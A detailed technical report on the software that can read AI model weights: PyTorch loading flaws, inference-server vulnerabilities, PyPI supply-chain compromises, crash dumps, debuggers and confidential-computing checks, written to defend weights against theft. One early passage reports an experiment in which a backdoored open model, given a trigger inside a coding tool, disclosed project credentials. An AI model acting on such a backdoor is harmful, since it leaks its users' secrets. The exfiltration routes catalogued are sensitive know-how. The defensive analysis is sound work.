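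Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within weeks but continued to allow empty tensors because PyTorch produces them. One of the resolved findings concerned a script that converted old PyTorch files to safetensors. The script loaded the files with unrestricted pickle, so an operator could run an attacker's code while converting them. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* drew a more confident conclusion than a one-week review of a 2023 version can support today, though a week is enough to review far more of a small library than of PyTorch. Hugging Face contributed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

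Safetensors files are unencrypted, so a stolen file is ready to use. The format also doesn't cover everything in a training checkpoint, which contains settings, lists and the state of random number generators as well as tensors. Gossman and colleagues report that tools typically pickle this remainder, which is often only a few kilobytes. PyTorch offers a safetensors option for distributed checkpoints, but even a short pickled section can carry an attack.

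A safe loader also doesn't make the model safe. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. When the model ran inside a coding tool and received the trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials.

### Flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch addresses the pickle problem with a setting called `weights_only`, which makes the loader accept only the limited set of objects a model file should need. The setting has failed twice since the start of 2025, and a newer PyTorch file format has a related weakness.

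| Flaw | Disclosed | Severity | Effect of loading a malicious file | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-32434 | April 2025 | 9.3 | Runs the attacker's code even with `weights_only` on | PyTorch 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | January 2026 | 8.8 | Corrupts memory with `weights_only` on and may run the attacker's code | PyTorch 2.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-4538 | March 2026 | 4.8 | May run the attacker's code when PyTorch opens a .pt2 file | None at disclosure |

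The first entry comes from OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. PyTorch's documentation had treated the `weights_only` setting as safe, so careful users relied on the option that failed, according to the project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025). Ji'an Zhou found both `weights_only` flaws. In the second, the loader didn't properly check the file's instructions or whether the stated amount of data matched the actual amount, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026). The severity scores use different versions of the scale, so small differences between them mean little.

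Attackers need local access to exploit the third flaw, according to *CVE-2026-4538* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. PyTorch's developers had not responded to the report when INCIBE published the entry. In VulDB's *Submit #774681* (2026), the person who reported the flaw explained that loading a .pt2 file, a format for exported models, could fall back to unrestricted pickle.

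Fixing PyTorch doesn't protect programs that never turn the restriction on. In 2025 CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, listed five unsafe-loading flaws in PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, including one in its code for distributed checkpoints. Versions of Lightning up to 2.6.0 still loaded saved models without the restriction, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31221*. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes the same flaw in a short script for shrinking checkpoint files. Such scripts rarely appear on lists of critical software, but they handle complete copies of the weights. Some training libraries are safer. NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel, for example, restricts pickle by default.

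Fixes can also take a long time to reach users. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Linux distribution as vulnerable. Many AI developers install PyTorch from other sources and can update sooner, but they have to retest their training code against the new version.

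## PyTorch, vendor libraries and inference servers

PyTorch, the vendor's math libraries, the inference server and the packages they import mostly run inside the processes that hold the weights. Code in those processes can read the weights without the special privileges that software on the lower layers of an inference node needs to read another program's memory. Operators also choose this software themselves and update it more often than anything beneath it.

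### What a Python process shares

Linux gives each running program, or process, its own memory and normally stops processes from reading each other's, but it doesn't isolate the parts of a process from one another. When a Python program imports a package, the interpreter loads the package's code into the program's memory and runs it with the program's rights. Even a package that formats dates can then read any object in the process, including the tensors that hold the weights, and open any file or network connection that the program could open.

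The same boundary applies on the GPU, where all the code in one process shares a page table and can reach the same memory. If the date package calls CUDA to copy a tensor back to host memory, CUDA can't distinguish that call from one made by PyTorch.

Nobody has published a count of the packages that one inference server imports. The nearest figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), which found 482 distinct packages in the code of language-model projects. Of these, 94 are in Python's standard library, and developers had to install the other 388. A single server imports fewer packages than a whole collection of projects does, but the count relies on the projects' own import statements, so it misses packages imported only by other packages.

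### PyTorch

PyTorch manages the GPU memory that holds the weights and launches most of the programs that use them. The most detailed count of its code is in *Source lines of code*, a page from OpenNN, a small competing C++ neural network library. It applies the line-counting tool cloc to PyTorch 2.12.0 and finds 834,319 lines of C and C++. Code in CUDA and HIP, AMD's equivalent, brings the total to 920,576. About half of the C and C++ implements tensors and the operations on them. Another 351,557 lines connect that code to Python and support training, for example by calculating how to correct each weight.

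OpenNN has an interest in making PyTorch look large, and it left out PyTorch's Python code because its own library has none. But an independent automated count, *pytorch / pytorch*, gives a similar result. It finds 1,190,840 lines of main code, of which 68 percent, or roughly 810,000 lines, is C or C++ and about 214,000 lines are Python. Tests add 476,501 lines. The page has no date or version number, so the two counts can be compared only roughly.

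Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) traced PyTorch's history in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* and found that developers had added an average of 0.4 million lines a year, most of which remained in the code. That rate implies a larger total than either count above, probably because the tracing tool also counts comments and blank lines.

PyTorch belongs to a foundation, so unlike CUDA it has no single supplier. PyTorch (2024) reported contributions that year from more than 3,500 people and 3,000 organizations. A recent Linux kernel release had fewer contributors, about 2,000 developers, though the two figures cover different lengths of time.

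### Closed libraries for the arithmetic

PyTorch calls NVIDIA libraries for the heaviest calculations. cuBLAS multiplies matrices, cuDNN performs common neural network operations such as convolution, and cuSPARSE handles matrices that are mostly zeros. NVIDIA distributes all three as binaries without source code, so the operator can't inspect them even though they compute directly on plaintext weights.

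Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) found in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* that compiled libraries make up 93 percent of PyTorch's installed size. These three NVIDIA libraries are among the four largest, and GPU code takes up between 68 and 91 percent of each of the four. PyTorch's own core library is 881 MB in the GPU version and 482 MB in the CPU version.

They also built a tool that measures how much of this code a job uses, without needing the source code. An application must request each GPU program from the driver by name before first launching it. The tool records those names, locates the matching blocks inside the library files and blanks out the rest. In tests on PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, a single job could run without as much as 75 percent of the GPU code and 72 percent of the CPU code.

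Part of that GPU code was never a danger to the weights, because a GPU can load only the versions built for its own generation of chips. Cutting the ordinary code helps more, since an attacker inside the process may be able to call functions that the server never uses. However, the tool keeps only the code that a sample job uses, so it might remove a function that an unusual request needs.

### GPU programs written on the node

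Some GPU programs are generated only when the server starts. PyTorch's compiler records the operations a model performs and merges neighboring ones, so that the GPU reads each piece of data once instead of several times. It then writes a program in Triton, a programming language unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name. Triton's open-source compiler translates the program into an intermediate form, and a closed-source NVIDIA tool turns that into instructions for the chip. Other software gives CUDA source code to NVRTC, a closed-source NVIDIA library that compiles it at run time.

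A node that compiles its own GPU code needs compilers beside the weights. The compilers don't use the weights, but they produce the code that does. In December 2022, attackers replaced the torchtriton package, PyTorch's own build of the Triton compiler. Servers usually cache the compiled code in a folder to avoid recompiling after a restart, and anyone who can alter that folder may be able to choose what runs on the GPU next time. Compiling on the node also conflicts with the rule that Thiergart and colleagues propose for Weight Enclaves, because nobody can test and sign the code beforehand. An operator could instead compile everything in advance on a separate machine and sign the results.

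### Four inference servers

*Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for Python projects that use any of five serving frameworks and found that vLLM was the most popular and the most widely adopted. Few projects used more than one framework. The search covered only public code, so it is weak evidence of what the largest AI companies run internally.

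vLLM is open source, and its breadth is the main reason for its size. According to Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, it supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator. The node in the trillion-parameter example needs one of each. Luu, who works on vLLM's testing at the company Inferact, thanks engineers from Amazon, AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Red Hat, among others, for their help with testing alone.

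Developers merged 1,918 changes into vLLM in June 2026, and the project aims to release a version every two weeks. At that pace, a three-month audit of one release would finish about six releases and 5,700 changes behind. The project runs 266 automated jobs to catch broken features and checks speed and accuracy separately each night. It doesn't yet measure how much of the code its tests reach, so its maintainers can't say how many lines a typical server executes.

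SGLang, another open-source server, belongs to the non-profit LMSYS. According to its own description, SGLang runs on more than 400,000 GPUs worldwide and reuses code from other projects, which are credited. NVIDIA supplies TensorRT-LLM and Triton Inference Server. TensorRT-LLM is tuned for NVIDIA's chips, and its speed comes partly from GPU programs that NVIDIA hasn't published, according to *Inference Engines*, a guide from the model-hosting company Baseten. Triton is a more general server that can run models from several frameworks.

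vLLM and SGLang compete, but both use FlashInfer, FlashAttention and DeepGEMM, according to Ant Ling, an AI developer. These libraries supply fast GPU programs for operations such as attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. An operator who switches from one server to the other therefore keeps some of the same weight-holding code.

| Component | Supplier | Source | Access to the weights | Published size |
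| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation | Open | Holding | 920,576 lines without Python code, cloc, version 2.12.0 (OpenNN) |
| cuBLAS, cuDNN and cuSPARSE | NVIDIA | Closed | Holding | No published count |
| Triton compiler | Open-source community | Open | Reaching | No published count |
| NVRTC and NVIDIA's assembler | NVIDIA | Closed | Reaching | No published count |
| FlashInfer, FlashAttention and DeepGEMM | Separate open-source projects | Open | Holding | No published count |
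| vLLM | Open-source community | Open | Holding | No published count |
| SGLang | LMSYS | Open | Holding | No published count |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Open, with some closed GPU programs | Holding | No published count |
| Triton Inference Server | NVIDIA | Open | Holding | No published count |

Some inference servers also put weights on additional devices. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Inference can keep part of a model on a machine's local drives when the model doesn't fit in GPU memory, as the textbook chapter *Production LLM Serving Systems* explains. Unless the software encrypts that part, the drives' firmware handles plaintext weights while the model is running.

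### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks the trillion-parameter model for the capital of France. The request arrives as text at the server's web interface, which checks the user's credentials, reads the settings and rejects malformed input. None of these steps requires the weights.

The server next puts the question into the layout that the model learned in training, with markers that separate the user's words from the system's instructions. A chat template, a small piece of code that comes with the model, defines this layout. The tokenizer then uses a fixed vocabulary to convert the text into numbers, one for each token. If the user had attached a picture, an image decoder would run here too. The question might now be a list of 20 numbers, which takes 80 bytes at four bytes each.

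The scheduler decides when to run the request and which other requests to run with it. It also assigns GPU memory for the conversation's intermediate results. It works with token numbers and memory locations and does not need to read the weights.

The request now reaches the first code that needs the model. A server with eight GPUs normally runs eight worker processes, each with its own 125 GB share of the weights. The scheduler sends every worker the 20 numbers and the memory locations. The workers launch the GPU programs, exchange activations and produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. The server uses those scores to pick one token, perhaps the one for "Paris", and returns that token's number. The tokenizer looks up the number in its vocabulary to get the text, and the web interface sends the text to the user.

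| Part | Needs the weights? | Where it usually runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web interface | No | Front process |
| Chat template, tokenizer and image decoder | No | Front process |
| Scheduler | No | Its own process in vLLM when there are several GPUs; the weight-holding process in SGLang |
| Worker | Yes | One process per GPU |
| GPU programs | Yes | On the GPU |
| Conversion of tokens back to text | No | Front process in vLLM; its own process in SGLang |

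Most of the code that handles input from strangers runs in the front process, away from the weights. The traffic between that process and the workers is simple, mainly short lists of numbers. In principle, an operator could put the two sides in separate partitions, as RAND suggests for its data centers, and check every message between them. Popular servers instead treated messages between processes as trusted, and several used a message format that could carry much more than numbers.

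### Messages that could run code

Many inference servers pass messages between processes with ZeroMQ, an open-source networking library. Its Python version has a function that receives an object and rebuilds it with pickle, the format that lets a malicious model file run code when a program loads it. An attacker who can send a message to that function can run code in the receiving process, which in an inference server may well hold the weights.

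Oligo Security found this pattern, which it named ShadowMQ, in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several other servers. The flaw spread because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both. In November, The Hacker News (2025) reported two severity scores for the original flaw in Meta's software, 6.3 and 9.3.

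| Software | Supplier | Fix | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data | October 2024 |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | Open-source community | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | NVIDIA | Added an authentication code to messages | May 2025 |
| Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | Modular | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact format for data | June 2025 |
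| SGLang | LMSYS | Incomplete when Oligo published its report | None |
| Sarathi-Serve, a research system | Microsoft | None when Oligo published its report | None |

The fixes offer different amounts of protection. Messages in JSON or MessagePack can contain data but not instructions to call a function. An authentication code blocks messages from anyone without the key, but the server's own processes need the key to communicate, so an attacker who had taken over one of them could still send a malicious message to the rest.

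Oligo, which sells a product that detects this kind of attack, also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. It did not estimate how many of the exposed connections ran vulnerable software. Operators can block access from the internet with a firewall, and Oligo recommends restricting which network interfaces accept these messages. An attacker already inside the cluster could still reach the channel.

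### Triton and SGLang

Triton runs models written in Python in separate processes and exchanges data with them through shared memory. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three flaws that together could have let an attacker without a password take complete control of the server. The attack chain began with a minor information leak in the part that handles Python models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* lists model theft, reading users' data and changing the model's answers among the possible results.

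Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaws on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix 81 days later, on August 4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) scores the best known of the three at 8.1 and lists every version before 25.07 as vulnerable. According to BeyondMachines, another flaw in the chain scores only 5.9 by itself, so an operator who updates only for high scores might have delayed installing the fix. BeyondMachines lists 17 Triton flaws, some of which NVIDIA had fixed in versions 25.05 and 25.06.

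Later that month, the Zero Day Initiative advisory *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described another flaw in how Triton handles messages between processes. A contestant had demonstrated it at the hacking competition Pwn2Own. An attacker needed no password and could combine the flaw with others to run code as the administrator. An administrator on an ordinary server can read the memory of every other process, so separating the workers from the web interface would not have protected the weights. NVIDIA has issued an update.

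SGLang's most serious recent flaw is in how it handles chat templates. In April 2026 CERT/CC published an advisory on CVE-2026-5760, which lets an attacker hide code in the chat template of a model file in GGUF, a format for storing weights and settings. The code runs with the server's rights if an operator loads the file and the server uses it for reranking, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. Avoiding pickle when loading weights does not prevent this attack, because the code is in the template.

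CERT/CC recommends rendering templates in a restricted environment that blocks arbitrary Python code. CERT/CC had received no response or patch from SGLang's maintainers when it published. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests the maintainers have since fixed it.

As with pickle files, the risk is greatest for teams that download models from strangers, especially on machines that also hold their own weights. The template code runs in SGLang's front process and doesn't need access to the weights. But Oligo had reported five months earlier that SGLang's fixes to its internal messaging were incomplete, so operators had little reason to rely on the separation between that process and the weights.

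### Compromised packages on PyPI

An attacker who can get his own code installed beside the server doesn't need a flaw in the server itself. Most developers install packages from a public store, the Python Package Index (PyPI), which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Most malware there arrives as a new package whose name resembles a popular one. In January 2025, two packages posing as tools for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were downloaded about 220 times before PyPI removed them, according to Positive Technologies, the security company that reported them.

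Tampering with a package that people already use reaches far more machines. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which lets programs call many companies' models through one interface. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process used. Attackers had compromised the scanner, which exposed a token that let them publish. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) had earlier reported over 40,000. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected machines was probably lower than either figure.

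The same campaign compromised telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service, for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Telnyx isn't a machine-learning package, but its case shows that the response to the LiteLLM compromise was not unusually slow.

Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that one LiteLLM version ran its malicious code only when a program imported the package, while the other included a startup file that Python runs whenever any Python program starts. If an operator had installed the second version in the same environment as an inference server, its code would have run in the worker processes too, even though the server never used LiteLLM. A list of the packages the server imported would therefore not have included it.

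The research company FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident. A plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, and a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone undetected for longer.

The malware collected credentials and sent them to the attackers. According to InfoQ, it could take login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes configurations and other secrets. These files are so small that a cap on outgoing traffic would barely delay them. A stolen cloud credential could give the attackers access to the object store that holds the 200 shards and, if the developer's access rules are loose, to the service that holds the decryption key.

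PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version because no version was specified. It recommends lock files that record a hash of every package, because a list of versions alone doesn't reveal whether someone has changed a file. It also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore recently published packages, such as those from the past three days. That would have blocked the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and telnyx. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises using a vulnerability scanner alongside it and letting those fixes through.

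vLLM's developers ran into the same weakness without an attacker. Their tests sometimes passed one day and crashed two days later with no relevant change to vLLM's code, and they spent hours looking for the cause. Luu found that FlashInfer had released a new version and the build had picked it up automatically. Other packages caused the same trouble. The project now locks every package in its tests and runs the full set of tests each time it updates the locks. The locks apply only to vLLM's own testing, though, so operators who install the published Python package need lock files of their own.

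## Debuggers, profilers and crash dumps

Some diagnostic tools on training and inference nodes copy a program's memory so that engineers can see what it held when it crashed. On a node that runs a model, the copy may include plaintext weights. Other tools record only timings, sizes and error counts. What a tool records matters more than the tool's size, because even a small tool can write a whole model to disk.

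### Dumps that the operating system writes

When a program crashes, the Linux kernel can save the program's memory to a file called a core dump. An inference server's core dump covers host memory but not GPU memory, so it includes any decrypted shards that the loader still holds and possibly the key that decrypted them. The kernel's `core_pattern` setting can name a file for the dump or pass the data to another program, which may store it centrally. Linux distributions differ on whether they keep core dumps by default. Operators can turn them off by setting the maximum size to zero and disabling any program that collects them. A loader could also mark its buffers and keys for the kernel to leave out of the dump.

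If the kernel itself crashes, a Linux feature called kdump starts a second, small kernel that saves the first one's memory to a disk or to another machine. Kdump needs memory reserved at boot, which some distributions do by default. An administrator can also trigger a dump deliberately, on many servers through the BMC. An unfiltered dump covers all of the host's memory. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster in which each server has about 2 TB of memory, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter model. Common settings leave out programs' memory and cached files, which removes most of the plaintext but not the keys the kernel uses for disk encryption.

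### Debuggers

A debugger lets an engineer pause a running program, read its memory and change it. The standard one on Linux is GDB, from the GNU Project. Without further restrictions, users can attach it to their own programs, and administrators can attach it to any program. Many distributions tighten this with a setting called `ptrace_scope`. When it is set to 1, a debugger can normally attach only to programs it started. At 2, only administrators can attach, and at 3 nobody can until the machine restarts.

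NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual describes a GPU debugger that extends GDB so that engineers can also inspect and modify GPU memory. If the system blocks attaching to a running process, NVIDIA tells users to run the debugger as an administrator or set `ptrace_scope` to zero, and explains how to make that setting permanent. An engineer who sets it to zero to investigate one fault also lets every other program running under the same user attach to the inference server.

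Engineers can also debug from another machine by connecting to a server program on the node. GDB's version has no built-in password, so the operator has to protect the connection. Debugging a live service is easy to notice because a breakpoint, a place where the program is set to stop, pauses every GPU running CUDA on that machine.

### GPU core dumps

NVIDIA's driver can also write a core dump of the GPU. The feature is off by default, but the program or whoever sets its startup environment can turn it on. The dump then includes all the GPU memory the driver can access, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. In the worked example, that includes the accelerator's 125 GB share of the weights. The dump goes to a file named after the machine and the process unless someone chooses another destination. A second setting, also off by default, lets a user request a dump from a program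 that is still running.

Settings in the startup environment permanently override any that the program makes later, so a developer who disables dumps in the server's code can't be sure that they stay disabled. The operator also has to control how the server starts.

Engineers rarely need the weights to explain a GPU fault. After a GPU program reads an invalid address, every later call to CUDA returns the same error, so the error message often points to the wrong line of code. The GPU records which instruction failed, and a core dump can retrieve this record (zdevito, 2022). Core dumps are especially useful for rare faults, which may not recur while a debugger is attached.

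vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* recommends keeping that record and leaving out the memory. Its settings skip the GPU's global memory, where the weights are, and several smaller kinds. However, NVIDIA's two manuals differ on whether the global-memory option leaves out global memory or only global data belonging to no particular program. An operator should test the option by filling the GPU's memory with a known pattern, forcing a dump and searching the file for the pattern.

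By default, a GPU dump also aborts the host program, which can produce an ordinary core dump that the GPU filters don't cover. vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) reports that these host dumps contain little useful information, so operators lose little by turning them off. Programs that share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service need the same precautions, because a fault in one makes the others fail too, and each may write its own dump.

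| Tool that copies memory contents | Where the output goes | Who can start it | Default | How to disable it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core dump | File or collecting program | The kernel, after a crash | Varies | Size limit of zero, collector off |
| Kernel crash dump | Disk or another machine | The kernel after a crash, or an administrator | Varies | Turn off kdump |
| GDB and CUDA-GDB | Engineer's screen or a file | The program's user or an administrator | Runs only on request | Set `ptrace_scope` to 3, remove the tools |
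| GPU core dump | File or pipe | Whoever controls the program or its startup settings | Off | Lock the startup settings, filter out memory |

### Tools that record timings and sizes

Profilers show where a program spends its time. The PyTorch and NVIDIA profilers use CUPTI, an NVIDIA interface that reports when each GPU program starts and ends and how much data each copy moves. The profilers write this to a trace file, which can reveal the number and size of a model's layers. The file doesn't normally contain weights, but CUPTI can still reach them because it runs inside the process that holds them.

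Engineers use PyTorch's memory snapshots to find out why a job ran out of memory. A snapshot lists the size and address of each block of GPU memory and the code that requested it. It doesn't copy the blocks' contents, so it doesn't include model weights. PyTorch saves the snapshot as a pickle file, so opening a stranger's snapshot in Python carries the same risk as opening a stranger's model file.

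NVIDIA's bug-report script collects logs, system settings and driver state into one file that the customer can send to the company. An administrator normally runs it by hand. The report doesn't need to include model weights, but part of the file is encoded, so customers can't easily check what it contains.

Fleet monitoring, by contrast, runs all the time. Lablup's cluster recorded 751 kinds of measurement, and five organizations, including NVIDIA's Korean branch and the storage supplier, shared the monitoring system. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that fetches communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. The records are usually smaller than 1 MB per GPU, but one round across 32,000 GPUs could still total 32 GB. An operator who caps outgoing traffic would have to analyze such data inside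 the boundary and send out only the results.

| Tool that records no memory contents | Where the output goes | Who can start it | Default | How to disable it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profiler | Trace file | Whoever controls the program or its startup settings | Off | Leave profiling libraries out of the server's image |
| PyTorch memory snapshot | Pickle file | Code in the program | Off | Don't call the function |
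| NVIDIA bug-report script | Compressed file, often sent to NVIDIA | Administrator | Runs only on request | Remove the script |
| Fleet monitoring | Central database | The operator | Usually on | Stop the monitoring program on the node |

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

The best-known case of a crash dump suspected of leaking a secret involves a signing key, which is far smaller than a model. In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators linked it to China.

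Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) describes how hackers could have obtained a signing key from a crash dump. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a dump that should not have included the key, but a software error left it in and Microsoft's scans missed it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the hackers later took over an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft and called this the most probable route.

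In a March 2024 correction, Microsoft said it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It also said the software error had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Its leading theory was still that the key had left through operational errors and that the hackers had reached it in a debugging environment. Microsoft added that its rules at the time had not prohibited moving such dumps out of production, but now do.

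The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents, was much harsher in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It concluded that Microsoft didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, even though the company had pursued 46 hypotheses. Microsoft had told the board in November 2023 that the September account was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only four months later, after repeated questions from the board. The board listed this delay among its reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

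The case is therefore weak evidence that crash dumps leak secrets, though it is better evidence that companies struggle to trace where a dump has been. An AI developer would have the same trouble if engineers copied dumps to their own machines and the logs expired before anyone investigated.

### Debug modes in confidential computing

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have a production mode and a developer mode called devtools. In production mode, the hardware turns off the GPU's performance counters, which could otherwise reveal something about the work in progress. Profilers can use the counters in devtools mode, according to *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. CUDA-GDB has supported debugging in devtools mode since version 12.2.

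Before releasing the key, the owner of a model can check whether debugging is enabled. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the GPU's attestation results, including one that shows whether debugging is enabled. NVLink switches report the same field, and Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists a similar one for the software image in its Confidential Space service.

The processor needs a separate check because TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, has a debug mode that lets the host read the guest's private memory. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for the results of such checks in the draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The format has separate fields for TDX's debug mode, kernel debugging in the guest, and whether the guest disabled debuggers when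 it started.

A genuine GPU in developer mode can still sign a valid attestation report, so the owner's policy has to withhold the key when any of these fields shows debugging. The report describes the machine only at the time of the check, so the owner would not know if an administrator inside the guest changed `ptrace_scope` an hour later. It is safer to approve only a guest image that contains no debugger and allows no logins.

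Production mode doesn't stop the guest's Linux kernel from writing a core dump. If the guest's disk belongs to the host and the guest doesn't encrypt it, the host can read the dump. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, part of its reference design, requires any component with access to plaintext weights to be inside the attested boundary. Applied to diagnostics, that rule covers the program that collects dumps, the disk that stores them and the machine where engineers open them.

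### How often large training runs fail

Removing all these tools would be simplest for security, but large training runs fail too often for that.

| Training cluster | Published rate | Average time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 504 GPUs (Lablup) | 17 failures in 55 days | 3.2 days |
| Up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta's Llama 3 (Lablup) | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 3.1 hours |
| About 32,000 GPUs at Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | 2.6 hours, with eight GPUs per server |
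| 100,000 GPUs at Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | Company estimate | 18 minutes |

The 18-minute estimate is shorter than simple scaling would predict. At the failure rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. *MCCL* (2026) cites a separate estimate of less than half an hour before the first failure, which counts only network link failures and assumes each link lasts five years on average.

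A cluster that fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover trains only 44 percent of the time, so it is important to find the faulty server quickly. Meta's tool does this without reading any weights. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

Some faults can't be diagnosed without looking at the weights. A faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini's. In one case at Meta, engineers traced a fault to 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, which they could hardly have found without reading the values.

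Failures that may call for a dump are a minority. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 5.5 percent of interruptions, though some took days to investigate. Adding software bugs and kernel faults, which may also call for a dump, brings the share to about 18 percent. Hardware failures caused 78 percent, and automated systems could often find and remove the faulty server.

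Lablup examined ten GPU failures and found no single measurement that reliably indicated trouble across failure types. Some of its servers slowed down without reporting an error, and operators noticed only by comparing one training session with another.

### Ways to debug without exposing the weights

Engineers can often reproduce a fault with dummy weights, which are random numbers in the same shapes as the real ones. A GPU program that reads past the end of an array will usually do so whatever the array contains. Meta's method for finding servers that corrupt data could probably work with dummy weights too. It runs the same short training job on many servers, with settings that make calculations repeatable, and looks for a server whose checkpoint differs from the rest. Dummy weights are less useful when a fault depends on particular values, such as a number that grows too large after weeks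 of training.

For the remaining faults, operators can filter the dumps to keep the failed instruction and leave out the tensors. This is much safer than scanning a finished dump for secrets, since Microsoft admitted that its scanning tools had limitations. Removing only the weights isn't enough, because a dump of the loader's memory may still contain the 256-bit key to the encrypted shards.

When engineers need the full contents, the node can encrypt the dump while writing it, using a public key for which only a small team holds the private key. Linux can pass a core dump straight to an encryption program, and NVIDIA's driver can write a GPU dump to a pipe, so the plaintext never has to reach a disk. At the 2.2 GB per second that Honeycomb achieved on one processor core, encrypting a 125 GB dump would take about a minute. The encryption program then handles plaintext weights, as do the tools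 on the machine where the team opens the file.

The machine used to analyze crash dumps belongs inside the same boundary as the training cluster. Microsoft's current rule against taking dumps out of production has the same effect. Even inside that boundary, a live debugging session would fit badly with the Weight Enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose, because they don't allow anyone to write and run code interactively. A developer who adopted this rule would have to test and sign analysis scripts in advance, and might lose some training time whenever a fault needed a script that nobody had written yet.

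## Total lines and vendors, and whether more code means more risk

The 32 rows below list most of the code that can read a developer's weights if it runs its own NVIDIA or AMD machines. No single machine runs all of this code, because some rows are alternatives, such as vLLM and SGLang, and others matter only for training. On Google's or Amazon's accelerators, those companies' own software would replace the NVIDIA and AMD rows.

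| Layer | Supplier | Source | Published size | Access to the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | Community, built by a distributor | Open | 30.5 million lines, June 2026 | Reaching; holding if it caches plaintext files |
| QEMU and KVM | Community | Open | About 1.5 million lines, 2020 | Reaching |
| kubelet, containerd and runc | Community | Open | None | Reaching |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | NVIDIA | Open | None | Reaching |
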